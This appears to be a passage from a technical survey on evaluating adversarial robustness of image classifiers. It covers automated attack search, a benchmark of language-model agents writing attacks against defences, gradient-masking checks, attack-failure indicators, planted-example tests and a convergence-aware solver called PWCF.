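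DUCAT was tested with three kinds of adversarial training, using an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The last column gives results for a 1,000-step version of DAWA that also targets particular wrong classes.

| Dataset | Training method with DUCAT | No attack | AutoAttack | DAWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 88.81% | 58.61% | 29.52% |
| CIFAR-10 | MART | 80.65% | 50.18% | 39.83% |
| CIFAR-10 | Consistency | 89.51% | 57.18% | 31.32% |
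| CIFAR-100 | PGD | 70.71% | 25.20% | 10.55% |
| CIFAR-100 | MART | 56.73% | 27.44% | 17.33% |
| CIFAR-100 | Consistency | 72.29% | 25.66% | 14.21% |

A plot in the same paper gives slightly different figures for the first model, 56.80% and 26.42%, but the gap is about the same size. Extra computation does not explain the gap, because AutoAttack used 4,900 steps and DAWA overtook it on this model after three. The corrected 29.52% is also well below the 44% accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network under AutoAttack, although the two networks differ in more than the dummy classes.

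Yu and colleagues describe such defences as deliberately exploiting a weakness in standard evaluations, but a designer who wanted only better ordinary accuracy could have arrived at the same method and tested it in good faith with the recommended suite. A new attack may also have been unnecessary. If the evaluator kept only the larger of each class's two logits and ran the existing attack on those, the margin loss would be consistent again.

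### Whether a program can design the attack

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, since no single strategy would have worked against all thirteen defences. A year later, Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) showed in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* that a program can do at least part of the work. They noticed that people tend to build adaptive attacks from the same components, and wrote a tool, A³, that searches through combinations of them.

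The components include attack algorithms with their settings, changes that make the network easier to attack, and losses. The changes either remove a layer or replace its gradient with one of three BPDA approximations. The losses can be targeted or untargeted and can use logits or probabilities. One of them is the logit-matching loss that beat *The Odds are Odd*.

A³ first looks for the changes to the network that most help a default attack. It then builds a sequence of attacks, usually three, choosing each one to work on the images where the earlier ones failed. To choose an attack, it tries 64 configurations on a sample of 100 images, keeps the best quarter, doubles the sample and repeats until one configuration is left. It uses a statistical model of earlier trials to decide which configurations to try next.

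The tool ranks attacks mainly by how many images fool the original defence, rather than by their loss values. An inconsistent loss that produces few real adversarial examples therefore gets a low score, even if its value is high. This is a practical way to deal with inconsistency when a suitable loss already exists.

Yao and colleagues compared A³ with AutoAttack on 24 defences. It found between 3.0 and 50.8 percentage points more adversarial examples on ten of them and was about as strong on the rest, typically in half the time. On five leading adversarially trained models from RobustBench, the two never differed by more than 0.08 points, which suggests that the standard losses already suit such models. For three defences, they also compared A³ with attacks that people had designed by hand. The figures are robust accuracy, so lower means a stronger attack:

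| Defence | AutoAttack | A³ | Attack designed by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| A detector by Stutz and colleagues (2020) | 77.64% | 26.87% | 31.6% |
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 5.40% | 2.31% | 0.16% |
| *Turning a Weakness into a Strength* | 6.25% | 3.07% | 0% |

On the first defence, A³ reached 39.54% with a sequence of three attacks and needed eight to reach 26.87%. For k-Winners-Take-All, Yao and colleagues removed the method known to be effective from the search to see whether A³ could find a substitute. On *Turning a Weakness into a Strength*, A³ did well by choosing a fairly weak version of PGD, which produced examples that the model classified with too little confidence to trigger the detector.

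So the claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated now looks too strong, although Yao and colleagues say that A³ automates only part of the process and that people still have to invent new attacks. The tool can only combine components that someone has put into its library, and it needs a correct definition of success. Logit matching might well beat a dummy-class defence, because an altered cat picture that copies an ordinary dog's logits would have "dog" as its largest logit. But if the user defined success as any label other than "cat", A³ would select attacks that end in "spare cat".

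Language models might take over more of the expert's role, since they can read a defence's code and write an attack for it. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, *AutoAdvExBench*, to measure this on 75 defences for image classifiers. To find real research code, they searched almost all of the 612,495 papers posted to a large preprint server over ten years and selected 211 varied defences with public code. They could run the code for only 46 of these papers, which gave 51 implementations. The other 24 defences come from a self-study course, whose creators had rewritten published methods to make them easy to analyse.

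For each defence, the language model gets the code, a working version of the defended classifier, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images. It has to return altered versions of the images that stay within the budget. Carlini and colleagues count a defence as broken if its accuracy falls below half of what it was without an attack. This is easy to check automatically because the score depends only on the returned images. The standard is also fairly loose, since an attack that reduces accuracy from 90% to 44% passes even if a better one would reduce it to zero.

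General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. Carlini and colleagues then built an agent that first runs the defence, then makes it differentiable, tries the one-step gradient sign attack, and finally extends this to an iterative attack. With Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent broke 18 of the 24 simplified defences. The paper gives its score on the real code as six of 51 in one place and nine in another. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it broke fewer of the simplified defences (13 of 24) but more of the real ones (11 of 51).

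Most attempts on real code failed before the choice of objective could matter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 defences running in the required form, made 22 of them differentiable, carried out the one-step attack on 13 and succeeded with the iterative attack on 11. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an early version of the TensorFlow library, mainly because the models kept calling functions that did not exist in that version. When a defence's gradient pointed in a useless direction, the agent never found the right fix. Giving it a published paper on how to break the defence did not help much.

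These results are from early 2025, and coding agents have since improved a great deal and even found new attack algorithms for use against language models. Better programming skill should also remove obstacles such as old software libraries and awkward code. The scores are therefore a poor guide to what current models can do, and they are little evidence of whether a model that got past those obstacles would notice that its loss was inconsistent with the defence.

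## Tests for whether an attack has failed

In most of the cases so far, people learned that an attack had underperformed only when someone else built a better one. An evaluator can often find out sooner, without knowing the true robust accuracy, because a working attack cannot produce certain results.

### Warning signs and guidelines

In their 2018 study of the ICLR defences, Athalye and colleagues listed five such results as signs of gradient masking:

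- **A one-step attack beats an iterative one.** Repeated small steps should do at least as well as one large step, so an iterative attack that does worse has probably got stuck at a local peak of the loss.
- **A black-box attack beats a white-box one.** A black-box attacker cannot see inside the model. A white-box attacker knows everything the black-box attacker knows and more, so a worse result suggests that the extra information, the gradient, is misleading.
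- **An attack with an unlimited budget fails on some images.** Without a limit, the attacker could swap a cat for a dog, so an adversarial example always exists and the success rate should be 100%.
- **Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack found none.** The study suggests trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget.
- **A larger budget does not raise the success rate.** Every change allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so a much larger budget should make the attack much more successful.

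The quantised pixel discussed earlier would show the last three signs. Its gradient is zero, so PGD leaves it at 0.60 whatever the budget. But any value above 0.625 fools the classifier, and a quarter of the allowed range is above 0.625, so ten random tries would find such a value about 94% of the time. In an image with thousands of pixels, random points rarely succeed even against an undefended network, so their failure is weak evidence of robustness.

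The 2019 guidelines by Carlini and colleagues, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, include similar checks and add others. Evaluators should confirm that the attack has converged, for example by doubling the number of steps and seeing whether the result changes. They should also plot accuracy against the budget, increasing the budget until accuracy falls to the level of random guessing. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 is enough to turn every image the same plain grey. On a test set with ten equally common classes, no classifier can then have a true robust accuracy above 10%, so a higher measured accuracy shows that the attack has failed.

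The guidelines also recommend trying a gradient-free attack and a transfer attack, and checking that the adaptive attack does better than the others. Anyone who designs a new attack should first try it on other defences, because an attack that has never broken a defence may not work.

### A defence that passes the checklist

Athalye and colleagues warned that their five signs might not cover every case of masking. Researchers nevertheless began to use them as a checklist, taking the absence of all five as evidence that a defence did not depend on masking. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) cites eight papers that do this and offers a counterexample.

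Their example is parametric noise injection, or PNI, which adds fresh random noise inside the network every time it runs. A weight or inner-layer value v becomes

v + α · η,

where η is a normally distributed random number with the same spread as the values around v, and α is a scale that the network learns during adversarial training. Popovic and colleagues trained networks with and without PNI on 100 ImageNet classes. They attacked them using PGD with ten steps and five restarts, then attacked the noisy networks again with each gradient averaged over 25 runs, as in EOT. These are the results for one version of PNI:

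| ℓ∞ budget | No PNI, PGD | PNI, PGD | PNI, PGD with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 65.44% | 70.26% | 62.70% |
| 4/255 | 50.94% | 60.60% | 44.50% |

At 4/255, the noisy network appears almost ten points more robust than the plain one under ordinary PGD, but it is about six points less robust when the attack averages the gradient over several runs. Averaging would not help against the plain network, whose gradient is the same on every run. Popovic and colleagues found the same reversal in all 16 combinations of network, budget and PNI version they tested.

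The warning signs compare attacks with each other, so they can miss masking that weakens an attack without changing which attack is strongest. In this example, the noisy network kept 71.24% accuracy at 4/255 under the one-step attack and 60.60% under PGD. PGD, the iterative attack, was stronger, as it should be, even though the accuracy measured under it was at least 16 percentage points too high.

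The claim that PNI passes all five checks comes from the paper that proposed PNI. Popovic and colleagues did not repeat the checks on their own networks, so one of the other signs might have appeared in them. They recommend adding EOT to the checklist, but say that even this may miss some cases.

### Six indicators of failure

The warning signs also don't show which part of an attack went wrong. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) looks for the faulty part by examining the attack's gradients, its losses and the points it visited. It defines six indicators and suggests a repair for each.

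| Indicator | When it triggers | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or computing it causes an error | Use BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | The loss varies sharply very close to the image | Average the gradient, as in EOT |
| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned a later point that fails | Return the best point found |
| Incomplete optimisation | The loss was still improving near the end | Change the step size or add steps |
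| Transfer failure | The result fools the stand-in model that the attacker used but not the real defence | Attack the whole defence |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with an unlimited budget | Change the loss |

Two of these need a threshold. For unstable predictions, let L₀ be the loss at the image and L₁, …, L₁₀₀ the losses at 100 random points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001. The indicator triggers if the average relative change,

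V = min( (1/100) · Σᵢ |(L₀ − Lᵢ) / L₀|, 1 ),

is at least 10%. V averaged 41% and 100% for the two defences known to have this problem and no more than about 3% for the other models, so the exact threshold hardly mattered. It might still miss milder noise.

For incomplete optimisation, let B_t be the best loss found by step t of an n-step attack. The indicator triggers if the last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement:

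D = |B_n − B_{n−10}| / (max B − min B) ≥ 0.01.

If the best loss rises from 0 to 1.9 in the first 90 steps and reaches 2.0 by step 100, D is 5% and the attack should run for longer.

Silent success is a programming fault in which an attack finds a misclassified point but doesn't return it. PGD can enter a region where the classifier is wrong and then leave it, and many programs return only the last point. Pintor and colleagues found this fault in the PGD code of CleverHans, ART, Foolbox and Torchattacks, four popular attack libraries.

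They then repeated the original evaluations of seven defences with known or suspected flaws, using 100 test images for each. The table gives robust accuracy in percent. The Auto-PGD columns show the results of an attack with an automatic step size and no other repair.

| Defence | Indicators triggered by the original attack | Original attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | Corrected attack |
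|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Unavailable gradients, unconstrained failure | 95 | 99 | 0 | 1 |
| k-Winners-Take-All | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 67 | 35 | 28 | 9 |
| Random input transformations | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation | 32 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Ensemble diversity | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 48 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
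| *Turning a Weakness into a Strength* (one detector) | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 77 | 3 | 68 | 1 |
| JPEG compression with a gradient-distorting layer | Unavailable gradients, then transfer failure | 74 | 51 | 70 | 1 |
| Deep neural rejection | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 75 | 2 | 20 | 3 |

Two sound evaluations, one of an undefended network and one of an adversarially trained network, triggered no indicators. The researchers were the first to show that deep neural rejection was vulnerable, and four of them had helped propose that defence.

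On k-Winners-Take-All, two indicators still triggered after the repairs to the attack, which suggested that a stronger attack could push the defence's accuracy below 9%. Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced it to less than 1%.

In three of the seven cases (ensemble diversity, *Turning a Weakness into a Strength* and deep neural rejection), Auto-PGD with ordinary cross-entropy came within two points of the corrected attack, so a better optimiser would probably have been enough. In the other four, the evaluator had to repair the gradient, average it, or use a different loss.

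Pintor and colleagues also ran Auto-PGD on six newer defences, most of them from RobustBench. Even with an unlimited budget, the attack failed on at least two of the ten images they tried for each defence, so they call all six evaluations unreliable. That verdict seems too strong for some of them. The attack failed on all ten images for Stutz and colleagues' detector, and its measured robust accuracy of 90% was indeed far too high, since Yao and colleagues' automated search had brought it down to about 27%. But the attack also failed on some images for the Carmon model, and the several strong attacks described earlier all leave that model with roughly 60% accuracy. An attack may well get stuck far from the original image and still search the small region around that image effectively.

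### Planting an adversarial example

An attack can also be tried on a problem whose answer is known. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, alter a defended network so that an adversarial example certainly exists, then check whether the original attack finds one. For each test image, they usually proceed as follows:

1. Sample 999 random points inside the allowed box around the image, and one point at a corner of the box.
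2. Run the image and all these points through the network without its last layer, and record the resulting features.
3. Train a new last layer with two classes, one for the corner point and one for everything else. If it cannot separate them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Run the original attack on the new classifier, starting from the original image.

The corner point lies within the budget and has a different label from the image, so it is an adversarial example. All the layers before the last one stay the same, including any that mask the gradient. The test also scales the new layer's logits to match the original range, because some attacks fail when logits are very large or very small.

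The test score is the share of images on which the attack finds an adversarial example, and Zimmermann and colleagues require at least 0.95. They also measure how often random guessing succeeds, since a test that random points can pass is too easy. They make the test harder by moving the decision boundary very close to the corner point, which leaves a smaller target.

A defence by Mustafa and colleagues shows why the test's difficulty matters. PGD left it with 32.32% accuracy, Auto-PGD with 8.16%, and FAB, the boundary-seeking attack from AutoAttack, with 0.71%. As the test became harder, the scores of the two weaker attacks fell while FAB's stayed at 1.0. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack passes, then checking that random guessing does much worse. This gives evaluators some freedom to choose a version that suits their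 attack, so they should report the scores of both the attack and random guessing.

Defences with a detector need two tests. The regular test plants an example that the detector accepts. An attack that ignores the detector could still pass, because the detector may rarely reject anything on this artificial problem. The inverted test therefore plants an example that the detector rejects and requires the attack to find a rejected one. An attack has to take the detector into account to pass both tests.

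The original evaluations of 11 out of 13 published defences failed. Nine of these defences had already been broken by other researchers, and the test led Zimmermann and colleagues to break the other two:

- A training method by Sarkar and colleagues had a test score of 0.04. The evaluation code had let some of the network's internal averages change during the attack, which altered the model's behaviour. With these fixed and 75 PGD steps instead of 20, the score rose to 1.0 and robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.
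- The attack used on a detector by Yang and colleagues ignored the detector and scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted one. A new attack, which fooled the classifier while imitating the features of an ordinary picture, scored 0.99 and cut robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

Two flawed evaluations passed the planted-example test. The one for EMPIR, the three-network vote discussed earlier, searched for any label that differed from the model's own prediction, when it should have searched for any that differed from the true label. If the model had already misclassified an image, the attack could correct the mistake and the evaluation would count that as a success. The test cannot reveal this error because its new classifier always labels the original image correctly. For the other defence, feature scattering, the test was too easy, as random guessing succeeded more than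 75% of the time even with 9,999 inner points.

Four later attacks scored below 0.95 even though they broke the defences they targeted. A low score means the attack probably misses some adversarial examples, but it may still find enough to refute a claim of robustness.

The test works with any kind of attack, including one that uses no gradient. But it needs adapting for defences without an ordinary last layer, and this may be impossible for some designs. The planted example is also a random corner point separated by a newly trained layer, so it may be easier or harder to find than the original model's adversarial examples.

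### Stationarity scores and attack trajectories

Another approach is to measure how much an attack could still gain at the point where it stopped. Let g be the gradient of the loss there and δ the perturbation so far. For an ℓ∞ budget, leaving aside the limits on pixel values, the first-order stationarity score is

s = ε · ‖g‖₁ − g · δ.

One test scores an attack by the largest further gain in loss that the gradient predicts from moving anywhere else in the allowed box. For example, take two pixels with gradient g = (2, −1), current perturbation δ = (0.03, 0.01) and a limit of ε = 0.03 on the change to each pixel. The score is ε‖g‖₁ − g·δ = 0.09 − 0.05 = 0.04, because moving the second pixel's perturbation from 0.01 to −0.03 should raise the loss by 0.04. A score of zero means that the attack has reached a stationary point. If the score stays high after many steps, the loss surface may be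 too bumpy for the attack to settle, so researchers treat a high score as a sign of gradient masking.

Talluri includes a score of this name in AUTO-ART, a 2026 testing tool, but defines it differently, as the average ℓ2 size of the loss gradient over a set of images. The tool combines it with two other signals: a large gap between white-box and black-box results, and gradients that change a lot when slight noise is added to the input. The full set of checks detected 11 of 12 known cases of masking, with a reported 95% interval of 64% to 100%. The paper reports a detection rate of 75% for the stationarity score alone.

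Even that interval may be too optimistic, because Talluri chose the score's threshold using the same 12 cases. All 12 involved masking, so they can't show how often the score raises false alarms. On ten RobustBench models, the score flagged the two with the lowest robust accuracy, but the paper presents no stronger attack to show that their gradients were misleading. The score's definition also has a more basic problem. A distilled network's gradient is close to zero, so its score would be close to zero too, and the check would miss it.

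Some researchers have also looked for signs of robustness in the whole path of an attack. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded 20-step PGD attacks on three small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. One network had ordinary training, and the other two had adversarial training with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. The adversarially trained networks had similar average loss curves, ending at 0.388 and 0.440, but their robust accuracies at a budget of 0.2 were 8.35% and 68.24%. Durgule concludes that loss curves do not reliably indicate robustness.

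This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the loss curves come from attacks with a budget of 0.1. At that budget the two networks had robust accuracies of 72.98% and 75.26%, so one would expect similar curves. The study's measurements of gradient direction support its conclusion better. The similarity between the first gradients of the attack, where 1 means the same direction, averaged 0.758 for one network and 0.198 for the other, although the two were about equally robust at that budget. The steadiness of an attack's path therefore may not show which network is more robust. The study covers only one small network design and one dataset.

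### What a passed test establishes

These tests are more conclusive when an attack fails them than when it passes. An attack that misses a planted adversarial example, or does worse than random sampling, has failed to find adversarial examples that exist. This does not prove that the defence is weak. Zimmermann and colleagues compare it to finding an error in a proof, where the theorem may still be true but the proof gives no reason to believe it.

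Passing these tests rules out much less. In the earlier two-pixel example, PGD with a step size of 2 loops forever and misses an adversarial example within the budget, yet it would trigger none of the six indicators. The gradient is available, the loss is smooth, and the attack never visits an adversarial example. Its best loss stops improving after four steps, so it appears to have converged. With an unlimited budget it succeeds, because the first pixel can keep rising. Random sampling would expose the failure here, since about one in 540 allowed points is adversarial, but it would rarely do so with a real image.

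If an evaluation passes every test, its measured robust accuracy is less likely to be too high for a familiar reason, but it could still be far above the true figure. The tests also depend on the evaluator describing the problem correctly, as the EMPIR case shows.

Of the six failures, a solver that reliably reached a stationary point would remove only incomplete optimisation and perhaps some of the unconstrained failures.

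## Solvers that report whether they have converged

PGD, Auto-PGD and FAB stop after a preset number of steps, without checking whether the search has converged. *Optimization for Robustness Evaluation beyond ℓ_p Metrics* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2022) proposed a solver that measures how close it is to a stationary point and stops when it is close enough. Liang and colleagues developed the method further in 2023. They argue for using it alongside AutoAttack because existing attacks don't measure the quality of their results and work with only a few distances.

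### Runs that end too early

Liang and colleagues tested AutoAttack's default limit of 100 steps per run by running Auto-PGD and FAB with higher limits, using 500 steps on 88 CIFAR-10 images and 1,000 steps on 85 ImageNet-100 images. They recorded the step at which each run found its best result, which in most cases came after step 100. The number of steps needed varied from image to image, and they warn that even the higher limits may have been too low.

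So the attacks had often not finished optimising after 100 steps, but their results may still have been correct. If the margin loss passes zero at step 5 and keeps rising until step 300, stopping at step 100 makes no difference, because the classifier is already wrong. Doldo and colleagues found, for instance, that doubling PGD's step limit made almost no difference on the Carmon model.

Auto-PGD's schedule probably also exaggerates the effect. It spaces its checkpoints in proportion to the step limit, so it can first halve its step size after step 22 of a 100-step run, but only after step 110 of a 500-step run. Unless the experiment changed this schedule, the longer runs were still taking their largest steps at step 100, so they probably found their best points later.

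### How the solver works

The method is called PWCF, short for PyGRANSO with constraint folding. PyGRANSO is a general-purpose program for constrained optimisation. Several better-known programs need functions that have a derivative everywhere, but PyGRANSO needs one only almost everywhere, so it can handle the kinks in the ℓ∞ distance and those in a ReLU network where units switch on or off. Its algorithm comes from *A BFGS-SQP method for nonsmooth, nonconvex, constrained optimization* by Curtis, Mitchell and Overton, who tested it on control-system design problems.

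The algorithm minimises a function f(x) while keeping several constraints c_i(x) at or below zero. For an attack, f is the loss with its sign reversed, and the constraints keep the picture valid and within the budget. The algorithm combines them into one penalty function,

φ(x) = μ · f(x) + Σᵢ max(c_i(x), 0),

where μ sets the weight of the objective against the constraints. Each step has four parts.

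**Finding a direction.** Sequential quadratic programming replaces the hard problem with a series of simpler ones. Near the current picture, it treats f as a quadratic function and each constraint as linear, and looks for the move d that minimises

μ · ∇f·d + ½ dᵀHd + Σᵢ max(c_i + ∇c_i·d, 0).

The matrix H describes how the penalty function curves. Calculating the curvature exactly would take a lot of computation, so the solver uses a quasi-Newton method called BFGS, which estimates it from how the gradient changed over earlier steps. For example, if a slope changes by 3 over a move of 0.1, the curvature is about 30.

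**Balancing the loss and the constraints.** If the proposed move makes too little progress towards meeting the constraints, the solver lowers μ and tries again. Suppose an attack has changed a pixel by 0.01, with a limit of 0.03, the loss rises at a rate of 2, and H is 10. With μ = 1, the best move is 0.1, which takes the total change to 0.11, far over the limit. With μ = 0.5, the best move is 0.02, which takes the total change exactly to the limit.

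A line search tries different distances along the search direction d until the penalty function has fallen enough and its slope has flattened enough. PGD, by contrast, takes each step without checking whether the step helps.

At a smooth minimum the gradient is zero, so a small gradient is a sign that the search can stop. This test can fail when the minimum is at a kink. For example, the slope of |x| is −1 to the left of its minimum and +1 to the right, however close the search gets. The solver therefore collects gradients from recent nearby points and stops if some weighted average of them is close to zero. For |x|, −1 and +1 average to zero, which correctly identifies the minimum.

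PWCF stops when this stationarity measure and the total constraint violation are both below their tolerances, which Liang and colleagues usually set to 0.01. In their examples, the loss improved only slightly after that point. Some of their runs reached the step limit first, in which case the evaluator can see from the two measures that the run has not converged.

This lets users check a result but does not guarantee that the solver will reach a stationary point. Curtis and colleagues state that their method has no convergence guarantees. In *A Sequential Quadratic Programming Algorithm for Nonconvex, Nonsmooth Constrained Optimization*, Curtis and Overton (2012) proved that a slower related algorithm, SQP-GS, is "globally convergent to stationary points with probability one". "Globally" means from any starting point, not that the algorithm finds the global optimum.

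SQP-GS samples a number of gradients proportional to the number of variables, which would mean thousands per step for a CIFAR-10 image. *A Comparison of Nonsmooth, Nonconvex, Constrained Optimization Solvers* (Kungurtsev, Mitchell and Vyhlídal, 2018) reports that GRANSO, the original version of PyGRANSO, was typically more than ten times faster than SQP-GS on an earlier set of test problems. It also notes that SQP-GS can converge to a point that violates the constraints, which its convergence proof allows.

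The faster algorithm has had mixed results outside adversarial machine learning. *Fast Computation of Sep_λ via Interpolation-based Globality Certificates* (2019) reports that BFGS always seems to converge in practice, and suggests adding a final gradient sampling phase for those who want a guarantee. *Robust upper estimates for topological entropy via nonlinear constrained optimization* (2025) found that an older solver designed for smooth problems was much faster than PyGRANSO and converged better on the paper's problems.

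### Adapting the solver to images

A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, each with an upper and a lower limit, which makes 6,144 constraints. An ℓ∞ budget adds another 6,144 if it is written out value by value. So many constraints slow the solver down, and PWCF folds each group into a single one:

√( Σᵢ max(c_i(x), 0)² ) ≤ 0.

If two values exceed their limits by 0.03 and 0.04, the left side of the folded constraint is 0.05. It is zero only when every value is within its limits, so folding leaves the set of allowed pictures unchanged. The folded constraint has a kink, which PyGRANSO can handle.

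For ℓ∞, writing the budget as a separate limit on each pixel value before folding also improves the gradient. The ℓ∞ distance depends only on the largest change, so its gradient is zero for every pixel except the one that changed most, and the solver might adjust only a handful of pixels per step. Folding the separate limits gives a non-zero gradient for every pixel over its limit.

PWCF also clips the loss, because a loss that can grow without limit may outweigh the constraints and keep the search outside the budget. It caps the margin loss at 0.01, since any value above zero already means the input is misclassified. For cross-entropy with N classes, the cap is ln N, or about 2.3 for ten classes. Above that value, the right class has a probability below 1/N, so some other class must be more probable.

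The last change is to run the search in two stages. PWCF first runs a few dozen steps from each of ten random starting points, then continues only with the most promising one. This saves computation, but it can discard a start that would have done better later.

The tolerance on constraint violation needs care. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03, a folded violation of 0.01 could mean that one pixel has changed by 0.04, a third more than the threat model allows, or that all 3,072 values exceed the budget by only about 0.0002 each. In either case, the evaluator should bring the image back inside the budget and check that the classifier still gets it wrong.

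### Results for the usual distances

Liang and colleagues compared PWCF with Auto-PGD on adversarially trained networks. The table gives robust accuracy in percent, so a lower number means a stronger attack. Under "Both", an image counts as robust only if the attack failed with both losses. The last row combines both solvers and both losses.

| Attack and loss | CIFAR-10, ℓ1 12 | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.03 | ImageNet-100, ℓ2 4.7 | ImageNet-100, ℓ∞ 0.016 |
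|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 73.29 | 94.61 | 90.81 | 75.04 | 75.04 |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 0.97 | 81.81 | 69.44 | 42.44 | 46.78 |
| Auto-PGD, margin | 0.00 | 81.06 | 67.71 | 44.06 | 47.54 |
| Auto-PGD, both | 0.00 | 80.92 | 67.33 | 40.86 | 45.20 |
| PWCF, cross-entropy | 17.93 | 81.99 | 88.71 | 42.50 | 73.92 |
| PWCF, margin | 0.01 | 81.02 | 68.20 | 43.52 | 47.72 |
| PWCF, both | 0.01 | 80.87 | 68.17 | 40.60 | 47.72 |
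| All combined | 0.00 | 80.77 | 67.26 | 40.46 | 45.12 |

With both losses, PWCF was very slightly stronger for ℓ2 and somewhat weaker for ℓ∞. Its lead on CIFAR-10 under ℓ2 is only five images in 10,000, so the tolerance on constraint violation, 2% of the ℓ2 budget, might account for it.

PWCF clearly failed with cross-entropy loss under ℓ∞. An evaluator who used only that loss would have reported 88.71% robust accuracy for a network whose true robust accuracy is at most 67.26%. Liang and colleagues think the cause is poor scaling, with the objective dominating because the gradient of cross-entropy grows as the loss rises while the constraint violation stays the same or shrinks.

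The 2022 paper claimed that PWCF needs "little to zero parameter-tuning". For the same network and ℓ∞ budget, it reported 73.6% with cross-entropy and 72.8% with the margin loss. A year later, cross-entropy was about 15 points weaker as an attack and the margin loss almost five points stronger. In between, Liang and colleagues had lowered the cap on cross-entropy from 10 to 2.3 and changed how they kept pixel values valid. They do not say which change caused the difference, but the method clearly depends on such choices.

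PWCF could still be useful if it breaks images that other attacks miss. Adding it lowered robust accuracy by 0.07 to 0.40 points, except in the ℓ1 case, where Auto-PGD had already broken every image. However, Auto-PGD did not get the same extra computation, and the comparison left out AutoAttack's targeted attack, so PWCF might add less to the full suite.

There is some evidence that PWCF and Auto-PGD find different kinds of adversarial examples. On 500 ImageNet-100 images, Liang and colleagues divided each perturbation's ℓ1 norm by its ℓ2 norm, a ratio that is higher when the change is spread over more pixels. The ratio varied more among PWCF's perturbations than among Auto-PGD's. Liang and colleagues recommend combining as many different solvers as possible, but concede that there may be infinitely many patterns to cover.

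PWCF did better at finding the smallest change that fools the classifier. Its average ℓ1 change was 12.02 on CIFAR-10, compared with 13.92 for FAB, and 408.1 on ImageNet-100, compared with 435.4. For ℓ2 and ℓ∞ the two were nearly equal. PWCF was also faster than FAB on average, except for ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10. For the fixed-budget problem, however, it could take about ten times as long as Auto-PGD.

Liang and colleagues prefer the smallest-change problem for another reason. The budgets in common use have little justification, and one network can be more robust than another at one budget but less robust at a different one. Measuring a separate radius for each image avoids having to choose a budget and shows which images are easiest to attack.

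### Distances that PGD cannot handle

After every step, PGD has to find the nearest allowed image. Simple methods exist for ℓ1 and ℓ∞. For ℓ2, attacks usually project onto the budget and then onto the valid pixel range, or the reverse, which gives an allowed image but not always the nearest one. Most other distances have no simple formula, and each projection would itself be a hard optimisation problem. PWCF needs no projection because it treats the distance as just another constraint.

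The benefit is clearest for perceptual distances, which estimate how different two pictures look to a person. One version runs both pictures through a trained network and takes the ℓ2 distance between their inner-layer values. Liang and colleagues compared PWCF with three attacks designed for this distance, using the ImageNet-100 validation set, a distance budget of 0.5 and a network trained to resist perceptual attacks. An attack succeeded only if it fooled the classifier and stayed within the budget.

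| Attack | Success, cross-entropy | Success, margin loss | Over budget, margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-LPA (penalty method) | 3.54% | 56.8% | 41.6% |
| LPA (penalty method) | 80.5% | 97.0% | 0% |
| PPGD (approximate projection) | 25.5% | 38.5% | 0% |
| PWCF | 93.6% | 100% | 0% |

A budget of 0.5 is generous, since PWCF found a successful change well below it on each of 85 images. A good attack should therefore succeed nearly every time, so the test reveals the weakness of PPGD and Fast-LPA but is less informative about how PWCF would do with a tight budget. Still, an evaluator who relied on PPGD would have reported that the network resisted most attacks, even though PWCF succeeded on every image.

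### A converged attack can still miss

Suppose an attacker's budget allows one pixel to change by any δ from −1 to 1, and the classifier has two wrong classes. The margin for the first wrong class is −0.2 − (δ − 0.3)², and the margin for the second is −0.9 − δ. The margin loss is the larger of the two.

The solver starts from the original picture at δ = 0 and climbs to δ = 0.3, where the margin loss has a local peak of −0.2. The slope there is zero and the change is within the budget, so the solver correctly reports that it has converged. The classifier is still right at that point, but at δ = −1 the margin loss is +0.1, so the picture is not robust. Tighter tolerances would only locate the peak near δ = 0.3 more precisely.

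Random restarts would help here. The margin loss has its lowest point between the two peaks at about δ = −0.32, and the 34% of random starts that fall to the left of this point lead the search to the adversarial example. Ten random starts would all miss the example about 1.5% of the time. A targeted attack on the second class would find it from any start, because that class's margin rises steadily as δ falls. In a real image with thousands of pixel values, a far smaller share of starting points may lead to an adversarial example, and restarts would then help much less.

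Liang and colleagues are aware of the problem. They use a similar one-dimensional example, where the loss has a stationary point at 0 and its maximum at 1, to show how a poor attack can stall adversarial training.

One of their own tests also suggests that PWCF misses adversarial examples. They used PWCF to find the smallest successful change to each of 60 CIFAR-10 images under ℓ1.5 and ℓ8, two distances that lie between the usual ones. They then set each image's budget to 1.2 times that size and ran PWCF on the fixed-budget problem. Every budget was certain to contain an adversarial example, because the first search had found one, but PWCF failed to find any for 13% of images under ℓ1.5 and 1% under ℓ8. Some of these runs may have reached the step limit instead of a stationary point, in which case the convergence measures would have given a warning.

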